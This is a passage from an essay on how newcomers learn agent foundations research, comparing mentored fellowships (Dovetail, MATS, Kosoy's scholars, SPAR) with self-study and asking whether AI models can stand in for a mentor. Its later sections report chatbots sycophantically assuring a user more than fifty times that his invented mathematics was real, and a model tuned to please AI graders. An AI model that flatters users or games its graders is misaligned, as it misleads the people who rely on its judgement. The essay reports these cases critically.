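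He had advertised the fellowship in September 2024 and funded it from a $60,000 grant. Fourteen people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three, and a fourth fellow continued from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers. He rejected some applicants because their mathematics was too weak and others because they were too advanced for him to help. The fellows were a physicist with a doctorate, a master's student in applied mathematics and two undergraduates. By mid-February he had paid them about $24,000 at $25 an hour, for roughly 1,000 hours of work, or 250 each.

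In that time they wrote four explainers, two posts with original results that Altair calls small, and two posts of ideas they hadn't yet formalised. They published no papers, because he didn't think they had results worth a paper. He had encouraged the explainers, partly because writing one shows people where their understanding stops. He admits the explainers took time away from research.

The fellows spent most of the first three months learning the background, as participants had at AI Safety Camp, so Altair extended the fellowship by four months. Soares had studied alone for just under 500 hours before the workshop where MIRI first worked with him. The fellows had half as many hours but started with more mathematical training, so these figures don't show who learned faster. Still, newcomers seem to need months of preparation even with a mentor.

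Altair did not check everything the fellows did. He couldn't keep up with four people's technical work, even on projects he had given them. He had let them choose the projects that interested them most, and they all chose different ones, which made it harder for them to collaborate and for him to be useful. They started reading papers and textbooks together without being asked. Altair thought much of his value came from being older and having worked at several companies. He had received funding and almost entirely positive feedback, but he discounted both because he had seen other people get them who he thought didn't deserve them.

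His experience suggests that someone without results of their own can help beginners write good explanations and prove small results. It doesn't show that such a person can teach beginners to judge which problems matter. One reason to doubt it is that the laser builders Collins studied failed when they learned from people who had never built a laser.

### The later cohorts

Alfred Harwood, the physicist among the four fellows, was running the group with Altair by the time Dovetail (2025) advertised its next fellowship. He had become interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in January 2024. A grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, paid for four to six places at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year. The fellowship would last ten weeks, with a possible extension to a year. Fellows would meet two to five times a week and have to produce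 a write-up at the end. Altair and Harwood didn't expect applicants to know the field already, explaining that "no one is an expert in agent foundations".

They now estimated that newcomers needed about six weeks to get up to speed, half as long as before. Their teaching may have improved, but the first fellows had worked only about 19 hours a week on average. Six weeks of full-time work is about 240 hours, nearly as many as each of those fellows had worked in total. Six weeks would be a real improvement for someone working half-time.

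The fellows presented their work in early 2026. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists Léo Cymbalista's introduction to computational mechanics, Winter Cross's talk on the structure of robust policies, and talks on world models and on the idea that rewards can express any goal. The clearest case of a fellow extending existing research is Santiago Cifuentes's work on a published theorem, which shows that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct its environment.

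The theorem's basic idea is that an agent's choices between goals reveal what it expects. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time. An observer tells it to push ten times and to choose in advance whether its goal is for the door to open more than k times or at most k times. If the robot is good at achieving goals, it will choose the likelier one. The chance of more than six openings is about 65%, but the chance of more than seven is about 38%. The robot therefore switches to the "at most k" goal when k reaches 7, and the observer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything in their environment.

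In Dovetail's advertisement, Altair and Harwood had already suggested adapting this theorem, although they proposed looking for a more plausible set of goals. They had pointed applicants to a theorem worth extending, which is a part of a supervisor's job that reading lists do badly.

For the 2026 fellowship, Dovetail (2026) offered £30 an hour and wrote a page on each of several example problems. ARIA's conditions limited places to UK residents and required everyone to finish by mid-August. Dovetail doesn't seem to have published an account of what this cohort produced. But people who didn't get a place can still try the example problems, so some of the mentors' judgement about what to work on is now available in writing.

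### Thomas Larsen's estimate

A testimonial from Thomas Larsen on the MATS website is one of the most direct comparisons of learning alone with joining a programme. He says he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have otherwise. His alternative was to study infra-Bayesianism independently. If he meant the thirteen weeks of the summer 2022 programme, learning as much alone would have taken him more than nine months.

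This is one person's guess about something that never happened, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. MATS had a reason to publish it, and people who gained little are unlikely to appear on the same website. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't isolate the effect of a mentor, because Larsen also had thirty fellow scholars, seminars and eight weeks in Berkeley. His mentors were Wentworth and later Soares, so his case doesn't compare studying infra-Bayesianism with and without a mentor.

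His explanation is more useful than the number. He had been studying the theory because he liked mathematics and had no view about which parts of alignment were important. Afterwards he felt able to concentrate on the most important parts and on what confused him most. Much of what he gained was therefore a change of direction. Vanessa Kosoy, who thinks the learning-theoretic agenda is the last best chance of solving the technical problem, might not count a move away from it as progress.

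### Kosoy's scholars

The closest approximation to doing the same reading with a mentor comes from Kosoy's own scholars. In 2025 she planned a three-month programme that would teach from her public reading list and a set of recorded lectures (Kosoy (2025), *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*). She had first given the lectures to her MATS scholars in winter 2024, and she released them publicly as *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* to complement the list.

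The scholars also get a limited amount of Kosoy's time. On its *Agent Foundations* page, MATS promised a one-hour group call each week, answers to messages usually within a day or two, and detailed feedback on drafts. For the 2025 programme, Kosoy asked participants to choose from her list of projects. A typical project was to explain one of the agenda's existing ideas more rigorously than anyone had before, and perhaps prove basic results that further work would need.

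Hanna Gabor's work on bargaining came from a project like this. At MATS, she wrote *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which expands a draft by Kosoy about agents that play the same game repeatedly. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each agent acts on the most profitable hypothesis about the other that its experience hasn't refuted. Both start by assuming that the other will cooperate even if they defect, so both defect. This refutes their assumption, and they try less profitable hypotheses until each expects something that the other is willing to provide.

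Kosoy supplied the original idea, and Gabor turned it into definitions, examples and statements that other people can try to prove. Gabor's post contains a proof that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent will eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. It remained a conjecture that two such agents will usually settle near an outcome that can't be improved for one without being made worse for the other.

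Another scholar, Ali Cataltepe, wrote a paper with Kosoy about how an agent might learn environments that are simple to describe but have very many states. For example, a few words are enough to specify the strings of 0s and 1s whose twentieth symbol from the end is 1. But a simple machine that reads them from left to right has to remember the last twenty symbols, which takes 2²⁰ states, more than a million. Cataltepe and Kosoy developed a language that captures this kind of simplicity better than counting states does, and proved some elementary results about part of it.

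Some projects failed. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* tests several mathematical settings for another of Kosoy's ideas, hoping to repair its known problems, and reports that none worked. That result could save the next person some time, but somebody learning alone might not have known that the problems existed.

Kosoy wrote in *Agent Foundations track in MATS* (2023) that her winter 2022 scholars had not yet published what she considered their most impressive work. One of them had by then taken a long-term position working on her agenda. People she mentored, including Gabor, Cataltepe, Matolcsi and Yegreg, make up a good share of the agenda's known contributors.

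However, Kosoy chose people who could already do much of what a mentor would otherwise have to teach. MATS asked applicants to her stream for experience proving difficult original theorems and turning vague ideas into rigorous mathematics. Applicants also had to solve mathematical problems. One person who tried them thought they could write tedious proofs for two but couldn't see how to start the third. For 2025, Kosoy expected to accept two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs, who had mostly learned research from somebody else. She described interest as "modest", then cancelled the programme for lack of funding. She referred people to PIBBSS, a fellowship where she later offered much the same combination of reading and mentoring.

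Before Kosoy cancelled it, Vinayak Pathak had asked in the comments for a list of possible projects, and she added some examples. Pathak now works at CORAL, her research group, but it isn't clear how much she guided him. Their joint paper is about a learner that repeatedly chooses among options when its hypotheses only partly describe what each one does. The learner's regret is how far it falls short of what someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. Kosoy had already shown that in a large class of these problems, a learner can keep its total regret growing only as the square root of the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds means ten times as much regret, so the average regret per round falls.

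She hadn't shown that a computer could find the right choices in a reasonable time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) identified a special case in which it can, and proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for them. This is a substantial extension of the earlier work by someone working closely with the person who framed the problem.

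According to her profile, Kosoy has since become a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, and her doctoral research is the same as her research at CORAL. She evidently thinks it worthwhile to join a research group even after founding an agenda, but this doesn't show what she learns from being supervised, since a doctorate also brings credentials and colleagues.

### Fourteen learners and one mentor

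Altair struggled to follow four projects, but Paul Rapoport mentored fourteen people on a single project. In SPAR, another mentored research programme, they built a simple infra-Bayesian agent in software. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as the first proof-of-concept of its kind. A workshop at a reinforcement learning conference accepted the paper.

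The agent has to find the worst case among infinitely many possibilities, but it doesn't need to store them all. If a coin's chance of heads can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected payoff of a bet changes steadily along that range, so the worst case is always at one end, and the agent needs to remember only 0.3 and 0.7. More complicated sets of possibilities have more corners, but the agent still needs to remember only the corners, and learning something new never creates extra ones.

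Aryal and colleagues found that their agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in an environment with unknown probabilities. It also took only one box in Newcomb's problem and so got the larger prize. The first result isn't surprising, because the agent is designed to avoid bad worst cases, but someone still had to turn the theory into a working program. The participants could divide up this work and run the program to find many of their mistakes. They also had Gelb's explanations, which they cite. One mentor can probably help many more people when they share a well-defined task than when each is looking for a different definition.

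### What comes with a mentor's advice

The main argument against mentors is that learners adopt their opinions along with their knowledge. Benson-Tilsen describes the risks in *Dangers of deference* (2022), while accepting that people often have good reasons to rely on others. Someone who copies an opinion doesn't get the reasons behind it, so they can't tell when new evidence should change it. For example, a student who has heard that the chicken rule is a dead end, but doesn't understand Troll Bridge, can't check whether a new version avoids the problem.

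People may also count the same judgement several times. Suppose a newcomer gives an agenda a 50% chance of being sound, and thinks a good researcher is twice as likely to endorse a sound agenda as an unsound one. One endorsement should raise the chance to two-thirds, and three independent ones to eight-ninths. But if two of the three researchers are repeating what the first told them, the chance should stay at two-thirds. This can easily happen in a field with about a dozen mentors who mostly know one another.

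Learners can also infer beliefs that a mentor doesn't hold. A mentor may work on a problem because it is tractable or fundable, and a learner may conclude that it is the most important problem in the field.

One commenter replied that delegating beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes people right more often, provided they delegate to mainstream thinkers. That advice is hard to follow in agent foundations, which has no mainstream. Another commenter suggested deferring to others only about what is worth investigating, then investigating it oneself. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a better way to defer. Participants could use Kosoy's project list this way, as long as they also ask why she chose those projects.

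In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen describes mentoring at MIRI, MATS, PIBBSS, SPAR and elsewhere. Newcomers went round workshops asking established experts what was important and what they should work on. He tried to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to", but never worked out how. Writing as tsvibt, he now advises mentors of motivated people to keep their advice firm but abstract. A climbing coach, for example, might tell someone to try more varied moves instead of showing them where to put a foot. Dovetail has taken the opposite approach, with problems specific enough to fit on a page. A beginner can start on one of these at once, but gets less practice in finding a problem.

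AFFINE's organisers go further and claim that the usual relationship between mentor and student "fundamentally does not encourage" the "heroic agency" they want from future visionaries. They offer no comparison to support this, and their own seminar had nineteen mentors. Matolcsi is a counterexample, because he wrote a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism after Kosoy mentored him. MATS's page about her stream links to the review for applicants to read. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi found that, among scientists more generally, the most successful students of future prizewinners worked on topics of their own.

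People who learn from a reading list also defer to the person who wrote it. Soares declined to justify his choice of topics in the MIRI guide, so a reader who followed it was trusting his judgement without being able to question him. A student can at least ask a mentor for reasons and notice if the answer is weak.

### Years on a wrong premise

Benson-Tilsen warns that people often go for years without questioning assumptions, even when doing so would change what they want to work on, and by then are too settled in their research to switch. He is worried about assumptions they take from others, but a person working alone can get stuck on their own in the same way, with nobody to object. The student who reinvented Slepnev's result in 2018 might have spent months improving it if nobody had replied.

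A mentor is most useful when the learner is relying on a mistaken premise that the mentor has already rejected, because one conversation may then save years. But if the mentor shares the premise, their approval will make the learner more confident in it, and regular meetings may keep the learner working on it for longer. A learner can reduce this risk by talking to mentors who disagree with each other. For example, Wentworth and Kosoy recommend different mathematics, so anyone who asks both will find out that the choice is controversial.

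Altair's three years without a result show how hard it is to recognise a wrong premise. He may have been following one, or he may have been working on sound but difficult problems, and a supervisor would have had to guess too. Benson-Tilsen also acknowledges that seriously doubting an important belief takes a lot of work, so nobody can do it for every question. A beginner who tried to examine every assumption before starting would have much the same problem as one who tried to read everything first.

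### Pay, company and selection

Mentored programmes provide money and practical support as well as a mentor. For its ten-week autumn programme, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. PrincInt, as the organisation behind PIBBSS is now called, offered $4,000 a month and help with housing for three months in London. Soares had to fit his studying around a job at Google, and other independent learners have had to live on savings. Pay doesn't improve people's judgement, but it explains how Dovetail's fellows could put in 1,000 hours between them.

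Working around other researchers also seems to matter. When PIBBSS reviewed its 2024 fellowship, fellows praised the shared London office, the convenient meals and the atmosphere of many people working intensely on interesting things. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave them at least 7 out of 10. But PIBBSS attributed that year's more sophisticated and complete research to the fellows' greater seniority, which reflects who was selected. The fellowship covers AI safety broadly, so its figures are only a rough guide to agent foundations.

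MATS is selective too. Kidd, who helps run it, put its acceptance rate at about 15% and wrote that many of the people it rejects are very proficient. He also credited its results partly to its community and curriculum. He thinks we should compare MATS with what junior researchers would otherwise do: apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether MATS is worth its cost, but it doesn't separate the mentor's contribution from everything else.

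Guidance most clearly helped with the choice of problem. Gabor, Cataltepe and the scholars who worked on infra-Bayesian logic all started from Kosoy's ideas, and Larsen changed direction altogether. Feedback on drafts probably also improved the scholars' work, though no one has published the drafts for comparison. Their ability to prove theorems is due more to selection, since Kosoy required it before they arrived. Deadlines may account for some of Dovetail's later explainers and reports, since Dovetail requires a write-up from everyone even though ten weeks is usually too short to get results. The fellows also made a habit of reading together, which shows that they could get some of the help they needed from one another.

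A programme with more good applicants than places could test this. It could give them all the same reading list, pay, contact with peers and deadline, and draw lots to decide who gets a mentor. Someone who didn't know who had a mentor could then judge the write-ups. At Altair's original rate, 250 hours cost $6,250 per person, so paying ten people would cost about as much as his first grant. With only five people in each group, the trial could detect only a very large difference, although Larsen's threefold gain, if typical, might be large enough.

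## Can AI models supply the missing feedback?

Someone studying alone in 2026 can ask an AI model about a confusing line in a proof and get an answer within seconds. Soares had nothing like this in 2013, so his experience and that of other early readers may understate what someone can now do without a mentor. How much a model helps depends on which of a supervisor's jobs the learner needs done.

### Slips and explanations

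A model could have caught the small misreadings that Soares lost hours to. It can also read a whole chapter along with the question, so the learner doesn't have to explain the context.

There is good evidence that this kind of help works. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. One week, half the students learned a topic at home from an AI tutor while the other half covered it in an interactive class, and the next week they swapped for a new topic. The median gain from pre-test to post-test was more than twice as large with the tutor. Kestin and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. Even the lower figure would move an average student ahead of about three-quarters of the class.

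However, the students were learning introductory physics, and the researchers had given the tutor worked solutions so that it wouldn't mislead them. The trial measured how well people learn known material, so it doesn't show whether a tutor helps with an unsolved problem.

Models can also do too much of the work. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high school students an ordinary chatbot while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without help. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Someone who asks a model to solve Garrabrant's fixed point exercises may therefore finish them all but learn little.

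Models now answer questions about the established parts of decision theory very well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 407 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar situations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. Random guessing would get 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A model this good can probably explain the Löb argument in the five-and-ten problem and find the faulty step in a beginner's version of it.

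### Proofs that need no expert

A model may still accept a bad proof, and a beginner may not notice. A proof assistant can check the proof. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions, so the learner doesn't have to trust the proof's author.

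Translating a proof into Lean used to take people a lot of work, but models can now do it. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model produced arguments for ten open problems and formalised each one in Lean. Putera describes on LessWrong how an Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem starting from Lean's three standard axioms. A beginner's lemma is usually a much smaller job. Someone who changes the agent's search procedure in the five-and-ten problem has no worked solution to consult, but they can now find out whether their conclusion follows from their definitions.

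Lean can't check whether the theorem captures the original question. In Lean, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Let A be "the agent takes the ten", let B be "the agent gets nothing", and let h be a proof that the agent doesn't take the ten. One line then proves that A implies B:

`theorem silly (A B : Prop) (h : ¬A) : A → B := fun a => absurd a h`

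The function takes a supposed proof of A and combines it with h to get a contradiction, from which anything follows. The kernel accepts this, and would accept the same line if B were "the agent gets a million dollars". The proof is valid, but it does not show what would happen if the agent took the ten. Reading A → B that way is the mistake behind the five-and-ten problem.

Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot. Suppose a learner proves that every consistent agent that can prove its own soundness, sentence by sentence, builds a trustworthy successor. By Löb's theorem no such agent exists, so Lean would also accept a proof that every such agent builds an untrustworthy successor. The learner can guard against this by proving that at least one agent meets the assumptions. But they can't prove in Lean that their definition of an agent is the one that matters. *A dataset of rated conceptual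 arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the faithfulness of a formalisation as an example of a question with no accessible right answer and no accepted method for settling it.

A model may also formalise something other than what the learner meant. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Learners therefore have to read a theorem's statement carefully even if the kernel checks the proof.

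### Good objections and bad ones

Researchers can weigh arguments even when nobody can look up the answer. Cooper and Oesterheld's team tested whether models can do this too. They collected short arguments on subjects including decision theory and AI safety, along with objections to them, and experts rated the objections.

One of the arguments tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes, which isn't a moral claim. Three experts gave the objection an overall rating at or near zero, but Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated its strength at 0.9 out of 1. A much better objection is that "all her beliefs are true" is partly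 a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to.

Newer models are better at this. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 objections. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because experts don't fully agree with each other, the highest realistic score is about 85. The best models were still well below 85, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that they would start to reach it in about a year. Someone playing builder-breaker alone can already use a model as the breaker, provided they don't accept every objection that sounds good.

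### Judging research proposals

A supervisor also has to judge whether a whole project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make this judgment in AI safety. They had a model write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time.

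The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Someone flipping a coin for each pair would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this is barely better than guessing. The other models scored no better than chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. So a model can be very capable at other work without sharing researchers' views about which projects are worthwhile.

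Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, the models did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs. The sample is small, but this bias would be a serious problem in agent foundations, where a beginner's question is often what most needs criticism.

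People found the task difficult too. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and even afterwards their agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgements made with strong confidence. In the comments on *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked the proposals over. Another commenter calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time or information. A mentor's first impression of an idea may therefore be unreliable too, but a mentor can revise it over weeks of meetings.

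All the proposals were for empirical projects, and the ten people who rated them were empirical researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so this doesn't test whether a model can judge a new definition of a counterfactual. The ratings also record which projects the researchers preferred, and nobody knows which would have succeeded. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, instead asked models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste. A test for agent foundations would be even harder to build, because experts in the field disagree about what counts as progress.

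### What experienced researchers report

Abram Demski, who has worked on agent foundations for more than a decade, reported in 2026 that Claude 4.8 was "over some sort of tipping point" for him, because he felt he could keep going and keep making progress in a new way. AFFINE's organisers also found Fable a large improvement on its predecessor for technical mathematics. Demski's report is good evidence that models can speed up an expert's work. But his experience lets him choose promising questions and discard bad answers, and a beginner may not be able to use models in the same way.

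AFFINE's organisers expect models to keep improving fastest at research within an existing framework, where good work is easier to check and reward. They think models are much weaker when nobody has found the right framework, and that people struggle to evaluate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. If so, the ability to find frameworks will become more valuable as models do more of the work within them. The organisers teach this skill, so they have an incentive to believe this, and they give no measurements. The results on Lean proofs and research proposals fit their view, but the trend in judging arguments suggests that the gap between the two kinds of research may narrow.

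The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees a more basic limitation. In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, he describes giving ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay of his. It named him as the author but couldn't explain how it had identified him. Models clearly have something like tacit knowledge, but Lee argues that they acquire most of it in training and gain little from later work. When a long task passes from one session to the next, only what the model has written down carries over. He concludes that people will have to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years.

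The ten open problems are evidence against that conclusion, at least where the problem is well defined. But Lee's point about memory is relevant to mentoring. After three months of meetings, a mentor may have a hunch about where a learner tends to go wrong and which problems would suit them. A model that starts each session from notes has only what someone managed to write down.

### Hunches, dead ends and references

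A model can help a learner turn a hunch into a definite claim by suggesting two formal versions of it and a case that distinguishes them, as MIRI asked receivers to do. It would probably recognise the reflection principle, which two beginners might not. But MIRI warned receivers against mistaking an idea for one they already know, and a model knows a great many ideas that it could confuse with the learner's. Nobody seems to have measured how often models make this mistake.

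Models should also be good at warning people about published dead ends. A model that could search the forum might have found Slepnev's 2011 post within minutes for the student who reinvented his result. Recognising a new dead end is closer to judging a proposal, so we have less reason to trust a model's opinion of one.

A model is less useful for helping a learner keep going, and it can't vouch for them to funders. A computer-checked proof used to be strong evidence of its author's ability, but a model may now have found it, so it is mainly evidence that the result is correct. Programmes such as MATS that ask for evidence of hard formal work may have to rely more on interviews and references, which are harder for self-taught applicants to get.

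### Elaborate theories with nothing in them

Models have also created a new danger for people who work alone. A learner with a vague theory used to get silence or criticism, but now an agreeable model may praise the theory, supply technical vocabulary and equations, and suggest ways to extend it.

The New York Times described a severe case in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked more than fifty times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He stopped believing it after he described the situation to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

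LessWrong's moderators regularly see milder versions. Raymond Arnold, who had hoped to teach research skills without mentors, reported in 2025 that ten to twenty new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive" process they thought they had discovered while talking to a model. Over a few days, that is more people than work in agent foundations.

Agent foundations is especially vulnerable to this because its real work can look similar from outside. The field deals with self-reference, minds and agents that model themselves, and few experiments could prove its theories wrong. More capable models don't necessarily solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues point out that one can have worse judgement if its developer trains it more aggressively to please users. Mowshowitz considers Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user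 needs.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a LessWrong guide, recommends that learners describe their idea to a model that hasn't seen the earlier conversation and ask for a critical assessment. This is roughly how Brooks found out. Someone with a mathematical theory can also try to state one theorem in Lean. If the theory is empty, they will probably get stuck on the definitions or end up with a much weaker theorem than they had claimed.

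In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators published a policy on writing with AI. They asked authors to spend at least one minute on every fifty words of AI-assisted text, and told them to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. To follow the second rule, authors have to find the gaps in their understanding before asking other people to read the theory.

The flood of submissions may also make it harder for beginners to get human feedback. Both Wei Dai and the student in 2018 relied on replies from other forum users. Moderators who reject many empty theories every day may turn away a clumsy but genuine first attempt, and experienced researchers have more reason to ignore posts by people they don't know.
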